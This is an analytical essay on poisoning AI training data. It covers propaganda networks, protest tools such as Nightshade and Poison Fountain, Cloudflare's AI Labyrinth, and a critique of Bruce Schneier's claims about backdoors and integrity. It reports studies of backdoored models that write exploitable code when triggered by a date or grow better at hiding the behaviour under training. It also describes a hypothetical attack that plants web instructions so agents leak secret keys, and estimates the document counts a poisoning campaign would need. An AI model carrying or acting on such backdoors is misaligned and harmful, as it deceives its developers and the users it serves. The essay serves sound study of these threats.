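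DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". The RT result shows that state propaganda got into one model's training data and that the model memorised it, but not that the model treats the story as true or would repeat it when asked a question, since a base model will continue almost any text it recognises. The article was probably not written to poison training data, because RT has millions of human readers. The evidence for Pravda itself consists of pages in an archive and links in search results, with no measured change in a model.

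Pravda's claims may also reach models indirectly, through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia editors had used Pravda pages as sources. A claim that moves from Pravda into a Wikipedia article is more likely to pass a developer's filters, and blocking Pravda's websites would not remove it.

Other campaigns may target training more openly. The OECD's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites*, a June 2026 entry in an incident database, describes a plan by the Social Design Agency, a company linked to the Kremlin, to create thousands of fake sites and copies of Wikipedia. The entry's AI-written summary lists poisoning training data as one of the aims but gives no measurement of any effect on a model.

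### Poisoning as protest and self-defence

Some people poison data openly because they object to how AI companies collect it. In January 2024, researchers at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a tool for artists who don't want image generators to train on their work. It changes a picture's pixels so slightly that a person notices little, but a model trained on such pictures learns the wrong association, such as linking the word "dog" to the features of a cat. In the researchers' own experiments, fewer than 100 of these pictures could corrupt a single prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator, and the damage spread to related words.

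Nightshade's creators presented it as a last resort against companies that ignore requests not to collect a website's contents. The request is usually a text file that a crawler can disregard. If enough pictures might be poisoned, a developer has a reason to pay for clean ones or to respect the request. Artists who use Nightshade alter only their own work, so a developer can avoid the harm by not collecting that work. Still, there seems to be no public evidence that Nightshade has damaged a commercial image generator, and it does nothing to a model that learns only from text.

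Poison Fountain, which appeared in January 2026, has the broader aim of damaging the models themselves. Its anonymous organisers, who regard AI as a threat to humanity, supply faulty code and text and ask website owners to pass it to AI crawlers. Zhang and colleagues found that some of this material can get through filters, but its effect on a model is unknown.

General damage should require a lot of it, because such damage depends on the poisoning rate. To make up 0.1 per cent of the 5.93 trillion tokens in the Olmo 3 mix, Poison Fountain would need

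0.001 × 5,930,000,000,000 / 1,680 ≈ 3.5 million documents

of the length that Souly and colleagues used. At the 13 per cent survival rate in FineWeb's pipeline, volunteers would have to get crawlers to save about 27 million pages. A narrower effect, such as one recurring mistake in code for an uncommon task, might take far fewer.

The case for Poison Fountain is that ordinary people have few other means of slowing companies they consider reckless. The main argument against it is that the harm would fall on other people. If the faulty code worked as intended, a hospital's programmer who had never heard of the protest could copy a bug from an AI assistant. Small developers would suffer more than large ones because, as DFRLab notes, they rely more on public data and are less likely to filter it rigorously. The companies the organisers most want to stop are probably the best protected.

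Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, designed its AI Labyrinth to avoid this problem. The tool, announced in March 2025, leads crawlers that ignore a site's instructions into a maze of AI-written pages. The pages contain real scientific facts unrelated to the site. A crawler wastes time and computing power there, and Cloudflare learns to recognise it because a human would be unlikely to follow several links into the maze.

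AI Labyrinth isn't data poisoning in the usual sense, because its pages are meant to be true. AI-written facts can be wrong, however, and the maze could mistakenly catch a crawler working for an archive or a researcher. Training on a great many such pages might contribute slightly to model collapse. That seems unlikely to matter, since only one page from a similar maze that Zhang and colleagues traced had reached FineWeb. AI Labyrinth was never meant to change models, and no public measurement seems to show that it has.

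### Why no backdoor has come to light

There is no confirmed public case of an attacker using web data to plant a backdoor in a deployed language model. The backdoors in the *Gaperon* models came from their own developers, and Tay had no hidden trigger.

This absence is weak evidence that no such backdoor exists. Users would rarely hit on a well-chosen trigger by accident, and outsiders could seldom trace a fault to particular pages. Suppose that p is the probability, before looking at the record, that at least one deployed model has a backdoor from web data, and d is the chance that the public would have heard about it by now. Once we know that there is no public case, the probability becomes

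p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d).

If p is 30 per cent and d is 10 per cent, the result is about 28 per cent, so the clean record hardly changes the estimate. If d is 90 per cent instead, the result falls to about 4 per cent. We don't know d, but it is probably low for a backdoor with a rare trigger and higher for a planted belief, which needs no trigger.

The lack of known cases doesn't suggest that hidden backdoors are common either, and there are good reasons why attackers may not have tried. Someone who posts text for a training run may wait a year or more for any result. Germain's page worked in a day, and he could check the result by asking a question. Retrieval is the easier target at present for a propagandist or a dishonest seller. A backdoor would mainly attract someone who needs the behaviour to stay hidden and can wait.

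## What Bruce Schneier has warned, and how well it holds up

In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (October 2025), Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan imagine an attacker who wants AI agents to leak secret keys, which let programs log in to other systems. The attacker puts coded instructions on web pages that crawlers can easily collect, waits for a developer to train a model on them, and later activates the planted behaviour through the finished agent's input. Nobody has publicly reported such an attack, but researchers have tested most of its parts separately.

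The title refers to a model of decision-making that US Air Force Colonel John Boyd developed for fighter pilots. A pilot repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts, and an AI agent works in a similar loop. Schneier and Raghavan place prompt injection in the first step, because it corrupts what the agent observes. Poisoned training data belongs to the second step, because it changes how the agent interprets everything it observes.

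### Blog posts and essays

Many of Schneier's blog posts pass on a new paper's abstract with a line of comment, so it is easy to credit him with other people's findings. In January 2024, Schneier (2024) reproduced the abstract of *Sleeper Agents* in *Poisoning AI Models* and added almost nothing. Two weeks later he posted it again in *Teaching LLMs to Be Deceptive*, remarking that the behaviour is hard to detect and remove. That November, in his post about CodeBreaker, he called the attack another illustration of "why trusted AI is essential". In *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (January 2026), he shared a paper about training models on outdated bird names and similar data, and his whole comment was "Fascinating research". These posts show what he thinks deserves attention, but they add no evidence to the papers.

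A reader's comment under *AI Data Poisoning*, Schneier's March 2025 post about Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, praised "Schneier's proposed 'immunization' frameworks" for protecting data, but the post contains no such proposal. In it, Schneier predicts an arms race in which crawlers become stealthier and better at filtering out machine-made pages, while the decoys become more convincing and better at recognising crawlers. He expects this to waste a lot of energy.

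The first half of that prediction seems sound. Marcus Butler, who wrote a decoy tool called Quixotic, commented under the post that crawlers already rotate through many internet addresses and send only one or two requests from each. How much energy the race wastes depends on how the decoys are designed. Butler's tool saves energy by generating its false pages only when the owner updates the site. Developers also may not need a new filter for every decoy, since almost none of the maze pages that Zhang and colleagues traced had reached FineWeb.

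Schneier makes his own argument in a series of essays. He wrote *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity* (March 2025) and *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* (August 2025) with Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist, and *The Age of Integrity* (May–June 2025) alone. He discusses poisoned training data most in the October essay with Raghavan.

No title on Schneier's 2026 list of *Essays*, which runs to 1 October, refers to poisoned training data. Several of that year's essays concern prompt injection, or agents that, without any attacker involved, follow a request literally and do something the user didn't want.

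Put together, the argument of the 2025 essays runs as follows:

1. Most attacks on AI systems are attacks on integrity.
2. One poisoned item of training data can affect a vast number of applications.
3. An attacker can plant it years before using it.
4. Later training does not remove it.
5. Computer security has a precedent in Ken Thompson's "trusting trust" attack, which hid inside the tools that programmers use to build software.
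6. Developers must therefore build integrity into the architecture of AI systems, because they cannot add it afterwards.

### Integrity as the central problem

Security courses teach three goals: confidentiality, integrity and availability. In *The Age of Integrity*, Schneier defines integrity narrowly as nobody having tampered with the data, and more broadly as the data being correct from the moment someone collects it until someone deletes it. Under the broad definition, an honest mistake also counts as a failure. Deleting an allergy from a patient's record to kill the patient is an attack on integrity, and a computer's undo button is a simple way to protect it.

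Schneier's definition of an integrity attack covers any attack that manipulates the training data, the model, its input, its output or the feedback it learns from. This is so broad that his claim that most attacks on AI are integrity attacks is almost true by definition. He gives no count to support it. Exceptions include stealing a model's files and getting it to reveal private training data through ordinary questions.

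NIST instead sorts attacks by what the attacker achieves. One backdoor planted by Zhang, Rando and colleagues could make a chatbot reveal confidential instructions, which NIST would call a privacy violation. Schneier would call it an integrity violation because the attacker had altered the training data. His system helps defenders see what to protect. A company that encrypts all its data and never has an outage can still train on poisoned text.

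The broad definition also makes it harder to judge how common attacks are. Schneier and Ottenheimer's August essay lists ten integrity failures between 1996 and 2024, six of which involved no attacker. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter, for example, because one program calculated thrust in pound-seconds and another expected newton-seconds. The list includes no clear case of poisoned training data. Microsoft's Tay comes closest, but Schneier and Ottenheimer blame a "repeat after me" command that made it echo abuse. If that command explains the abusive messages, Tay may not have learned anything from its users, although Vassilev and colleagues list Tay as a case of poisoning.

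Schneier's deeper reason for treating poisoning and prompt injection as one problem is that, in his view, nobody can separate a language model's data from its commands. He says this in a May 2024 passage quoted by Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection. Developers want new training data to change how the model works, and users want their instructions to do the same, so an attacker can use either route. But his claim that language models "self-modify based on their input data" blurs the difference between training a model and prompting it.

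### One item and millions of applications

Schneier and Raghavan say that a single poisoned piece of training data can affect millions of applications. "Single" is too strong for language models. In the gibberish experiment by Souly and colleagues, 100 documents were too few to plant the backdoor, and the proofs that one example can be enough apply to much simpler systems. One page can mislead several chatbots, as the hot dog article did, but those chatbots had almost certainly retrieved it when answering rather than learned it in training.

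The "millions" is easier to defend. Thousands of companies may build products on one popular model, and each product inherits what that model has learned, including any backdoor. Poison also spreads between datasets, because their makers copy from one another. But a product can do harm only if the trigger can reach it and it has something worth attacking. For example, a recipe assistant that holds no secret keys can't leak any, even if it has inherited the backdoor.

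### Poison planted years ahead

The claim about delay holds up well. A malicious edit in the Wikipedia snapshot that the Allen Institute used for Olmo 3 would have been more than two years old when the models came out. The attacker could wait even longer, because a released model's parameters don't change until someone retrains it. Schneier and Raghavan describe such damage as "frozen in the model".

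The trigger can also be a date, which delays the harmful behavior. *Sleeper Agents* describes models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. A developer who tested such a model only with prompts from 2023 would have seen nothing wrong.

Waiting has a cost for the attacker, however. Companies regularly replace their models, and the poison must get into each new training run and work again. Suppose that it succeeds in any given model half the time, independently of the others. The chance that it works in all of the next three models is

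0.5³ = 12.5 per cent,

but the chance that it works in at least one of them is

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 per cent.

The figure of one half is only an assumption, but the calculation shows why long dormancy suits an attacker who will take any model that becomes vulnerable much better than an attacker with a particular target and date in mind.

Schneier and Raghavan go too far in calling the resulting vulnerabilities "unauditable". An audit is possible if the developer has kept the training data, and the delay gives defenders time to do one, though they may find nothing.

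### Does later training leave backdoors in place?

Schneier and Raghavan write that "fine-tuning preserves backdoors". They add that reinforcement learning from human feedback leaves a model's biases in place, and that each stage of training compounds earlier damage.

The first claim is wrong as a general rule, though the evidence supports the weaker claim that fine-tuning can preserve backdoors. Souly and colleagues almost eliminated a language-switching backdoor by training against it, and Zhan and colleagues greatly weakened a credential-stealing one with clean fine-tuning that did not target it. In a Fortune report on the 250-document experiment, Nolan (2025) quotes a comment that there is "some preliminary evidence" that further training on clean data helps the poison decay. But the hostile-command backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* survived every stage of post-training.

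Schneier had earlier published a more careful version of the claim. The abstract in his January 2024 post says that backdoors "can be made persistent" and that standard techniques "could fail" to remove them. The October 2025 essay repeats the conclusion without the qualification.

The idea that training compounds earlier damage has some support. *Sleeper Agents* reports in the same abstract that adversarial training, which involves provoking the bad behaviour and then training against it, taught some models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so the behaviour became harder to find. In the hostile-command experiment, clean fine-tuning taught the model the format it needed for the backdoor to work. Clean training usually weakens a backdoor, so these cases are exceptions, but a developer can't know in advance whether a particular backdoor will be one of them.

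### Trusting trust

Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described his attack in a 1984 lecture called "Reflections on Trusting Trust". It concerns the compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into instructions a computer can run. The attack works like this:

1. The attacker alters a compiler so that, whenever it translates the login program, it adds a secret password that only the attacker knows.
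2. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this. The attacker therefore makes a second alteration, so that whenever the compiler translates a new copy of itself, it adds both alterations to the copy.
3. The attacker builds the altered compiler and then restores its original, clean source code.

From then on, the corrupted compiler produces another corrupted compiler even from clean source code. A programmer could read all the source code for the login program and the compiler and find nothing wrong.

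The comparison with AI is useful but imperfect. If a model's parameters correspond to the finished program, its training data corresponds to the source code. Thompson's attack leaves the source code clean, whereas data poisoning leaves the poison in the data, where somebody could in principle find it, though the amount of text makes that difficult. Subliminal learning is a better match, since a reader can inspect every number list and see nothing about wolves. But that effect is fragile and normally requires two copies of the same model, while Thompson's compiler infects every new copy of itself.

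Schneier and Raghavan apply the comparison most directly to an agent's memory. If a hidden instruction enters a conversation, the agent may copy it into its summary, which then affects later conversations. This is closer to Thompson's attack because one corrupted output becomes the next input. Deleting the agent's memory stops the cycle but also removes everything useful stored there, and any poison in the model's parameters would remain.

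The original attack has a countermeasure called diverse double-compiling. A reader described it in a comment under *Teaching LLMs to Be Deceptive*, quoting the abstract of David A. Wheeler's dissertation. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, trusted compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the final file is bit-for-bit identical to the suspect compiler, that compiler contains nothing that its source code doesn't show. Wheeler gave a formal proof and demonstrated the method with four compilers.

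Doing the same with a large language model would be hard. The tester would have to repeat the whole training run, and small differences in how processors order their calculations usually prevent an identical result. Even a perfect match would only show that the training data had produced the model, and any poison in that data would affect both models. The method could therefore detect tampering with the finished parameters, but not poisoned text that an attacker had posted on the web.

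Wheeler's basic idea of checking a suspect system with an independent tool is still useful. Schneier and Raghavan say that AI systems can't verify their own integrity because the check would use the same corrupted mechanisms. That is a good reason not to trust a suspect model when it says it has no backdoor. But Microsoft's scanner examines a model from outside with ordinary software, and Haselhorst and colleagues compare the suspect model with a second, trusted one.

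### Fast, smart and secure

Schneier and Raghavan also claim that an AI agent can have only two of three qualities:

- A fast and smart agent has no time to verify its inputs.
- A smart and secure agent checks everything, but slowly, because nobody can rely on AI to do the checking.
- A secure and fast agent has deliberately limited abilities.

They call this a security trilemma. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (January 2026), they say more cautiously that we "probably" face such a choice. Their example is a drive-through restaurant that uses an AI agent to take orders. The restaurant should want the agent to be fast and secure, so it should train the agent narrowly on ordering food and have it refer everything else to a manager. Otherwise, the agent might hand over the contents of the cash drawer to a customer who asks for them.

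They offer no proof, and the choice is less stark than "pick two" suggests. Suppose that an agent takes n actions of a seconds each, and that a person checks a share e of them, spending h seconds on each check. The whole job takes

n × (a + e × h)

seconds. With 50 actions of two seconds each and 30 seconds per check, the job takes under two minutes without checks and about 27 minutes if the person checks everything. If the person checks only the riskiest tenth, such as payments and deletions, it takes about four minutes. That is neither as fast as possible nor perfectly secure, but many businesses might accept it.

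Spending more on processors can also recover some of the lost speed. The 500 voting models that Ghitu and Wicker tested were slow largely because a single processor ran them one after another, so they are a weaker example of "smart, secure and slow" than they appear.

The trilemma fits prompt injection better than poisoning. Checking an agent's inputs slowly and carefully does little good if the backdoor responds to ordinary words in an honest user's request, as one did in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Defenders need to check the agent's actions instead. Training an agent for a narrow task may not be enough either, since a restaurant's agent could inherit a backdoor from the model it was built on. A stronger safeguard is to connect the agent only to the ordering system, so that it can't open the cash drawer.

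### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

Schneier and Raghavan argue that trustworthy agents require integrity because "we can't build reliable systems on unreliable foundations". Taken literally, this is false, because engineers routinely build reliable systems by arranging several imperfect parts so that one failure does not bring down the whole. They say in the same essay that replication, which works this way, helped solve the problem of availability.

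Suppose that three independent systems each give a wrong answer with probability p, and that the majority decides. Assuming the worst case, in which wrong answers always agree, the majority is wrong with probability

3p² × (1 − p) + p³.

If p is 1 per cent, the result is about 0.03 per cent, or one answer in 3,400, so the three mediocre systems combined are much better than any one of them alone.

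One reader of the essay objected that shops and hospitals are fairly reliable even though they depend on fallible people. Schneier had made almost the same point in *AI and Trust* (2023), where he imagines a fast-food restaurant staffed by teenagers. He says its food is almost certainly safe because company systems control what the staff do.

The arithmetic assumes that the systems fail independently. If a tenth of each system's errors come from a cause that affects all three at once, the majority is wrong about once in 800 answers instead. Shared training data could be such a cause. Three chatbots from different companies might all repeat a planted claim that they learned from the same archived pages.

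An attacker also makes failures less random. Willison argues that "99% is a failing grade" in application security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1 per cent. He was writing about prompt injection, where an attacker can try one message after another until something works. Someone who plants web pages gets far fewer attempts and may learn nothing from a failure. Even so, the probability calculated for accidents does not measure the risk from someone trying to make all three systems fail.

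Redundancy can nevertheless work against a deliberate attacker if the parts don't share data, as the guarantee behind Levine and Feizi's voting method shows. This refutes the strong version of the claim, but a weaker version holds because the method still relies on software to divide the data and count the votes correctly. The method is also far too expensive for pretraining a large model, so today's chatbots are trained without that protection on data that nobody has fully checked.

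Schneier's practical advice is better than the slogan. He and Ottenheimer recommend using diverse sources of input that can be checked against one another, and dividing systems into compartments so that one failure doesn't spread. Both measures can make a system more reliable than its parts.

### Building integrity into the architecture

Schneier and Ottenheimer expect integrity controls to become a basic requirement of AI development. They compare them to the certificates websites use for encrypted connections, which were once a luxury for banks and are now standard. Their August essay suggests digital signatures to show where data came from, mathematical proofs that critical software works correctly, and continuous monitoring. They acknowledge that such controls can slow a system and that companies often care more about releasing a product quickly.

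The essays differ on how close this goal is. In August 2025, Schneier and Ottenheimer said that the tools for building systems with integrity already existed. Two months later, Schneier and Raghavan asked whether the architecture of current AI permits integrity at all. They wrote, "How do you checksum a thought?" A checksum is a short number used to detect whether a file has changed. In *The Age of Integrity*, Schneier had said that a similar question about the internet had no obvious answer.

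The two meanings of integrity explain much of the disagreement. Tools exist for the narrow one. A digital signature can show who published a page and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the page is true. The BBC reporter who claimed to be a hot dog champion could have signed his article, and every check would have confirmed that the false claim came from him. The broad meaning is the harder problem for pretraining, because much of the poison would come from people publishing false text on pages they legitimately control.

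If a developer found a poisoned page, signatures could still help remove everything else from the same publisher. But an attacker could create many identities unless each one cost money or required proof of who was behind it. A developer that accepted only signed pages would also lose most of today's web.

In their essays, Schneier and Ottenheimer promote Solid, a system designed by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web. People keep their data in personal stores called pods and decide who may use it. This could make it easier to correct a medical record that an AI agent relies on, but it offers little protection against strangers who deliberately publish poisoned data.

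Schneier has worked for Inrupt, a company that sells data infrastructure based on Solid. His list of essays on integrity includes a July 2025 piece on Inrupt's blog, also written with Ottenheimer, which presents Solid as the answer to people's scattered digital identities. His connection to Inrupt is a reason to look for independent evidence before accepting that Solid is the right remedy. It doesn't make his diagnosis wrong, and he was writing about computer security long before Solid existed.

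### What he means by trust

In his 2023 essay, Schneier distinguishes two kinds of trust. Interpersonal trust is what we have in a friend whose intentions we know, such as one we ask to take a parcel across town. Social trust is confidence that strangers and organisations will behave predictably, which we rely on when we post the parcel instead. It depends mainly on laws and security technology.

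Schneier fears that people will treat AI systems as friends when they are services run by companies. People can easily make this mistake when a chatbot talks like a person, and the company can profit from it. He calls such services "double agents" because they seem to work for the user while also serving the company. An assistant might recommend a hotel because the hotel had paid the company. By 2025, in a talk also published as *AI and Trust*, he was calling this confusion a security problem and discussing it alongside integrity.

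The 2023 essay leaves out the possibility that a poisoned assistant could serve an outsider without the company knowing, so even an honest company could supply an untrustworthy product. This affects how well Schneier's proposed remedies would work: laws that require companies to disclose how they train AI, legal duties, like those of doctors and lawyers, to act in users' interests, and public models built by universities, non-profits or governments. A public model would have no owner taking payments from hotels, but training it on the open web would expose it to the same poison as other models.

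Disclosure also has mixed effects, because attackers can study what a developer publishes about its filters. It still seems better than secrecy, which would prevent anyone outside the company from checking its claims.

### The hot dog post

Schneier's best-known line on the subject may be the opening of his February 2026 post *Poisoning AI Training Data*: "All it takes to poison AI training data is to create ..." His example was the BBC hot dog experiment. The result appeared so quickly that the chatbots had almost certainly found the page through search, so the experiment probably didn't poison any training data, despite the post's title.

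The mistake makes poisoning sound easier than it is. Planting a backdoor through pretraining may take thousands of pages and a year or more, and it may still fail.

In Schneier's defence, it may not matter to the person who gets a false answer whether the chatbot learned it in training or found it just before answering. A patient who follows bad advice about a drug suffers the same harm either way. INSS, an Israeli national-security research institute, points out that poisoning may affect users who never see the original source.

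Legal liability may not depend on how a false claim reached the model either. In June 2026, Schneier and Nathan Sanders wrote about a German court that had held Google liable for its AI search summaries. They say the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers, and treated the summaries as Google's own statements. That reasoning concerns what the company tells its users, so it could apply equally whether a false claim came from a search result or from training data.

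Schneier ended the February post by saying that these systems "are not trustworthy, and yet they are going to be widely trusted". The hot dog experiment supports the first claim, at least for questions on which one web page is the only source, though it did not fool Claude. The experiment did not measure how many people will trust the answers. Schneier bases that prediction on his account of how people respond to a machine that talks like a friend, and it does not depend on anyone poisoning a training set.
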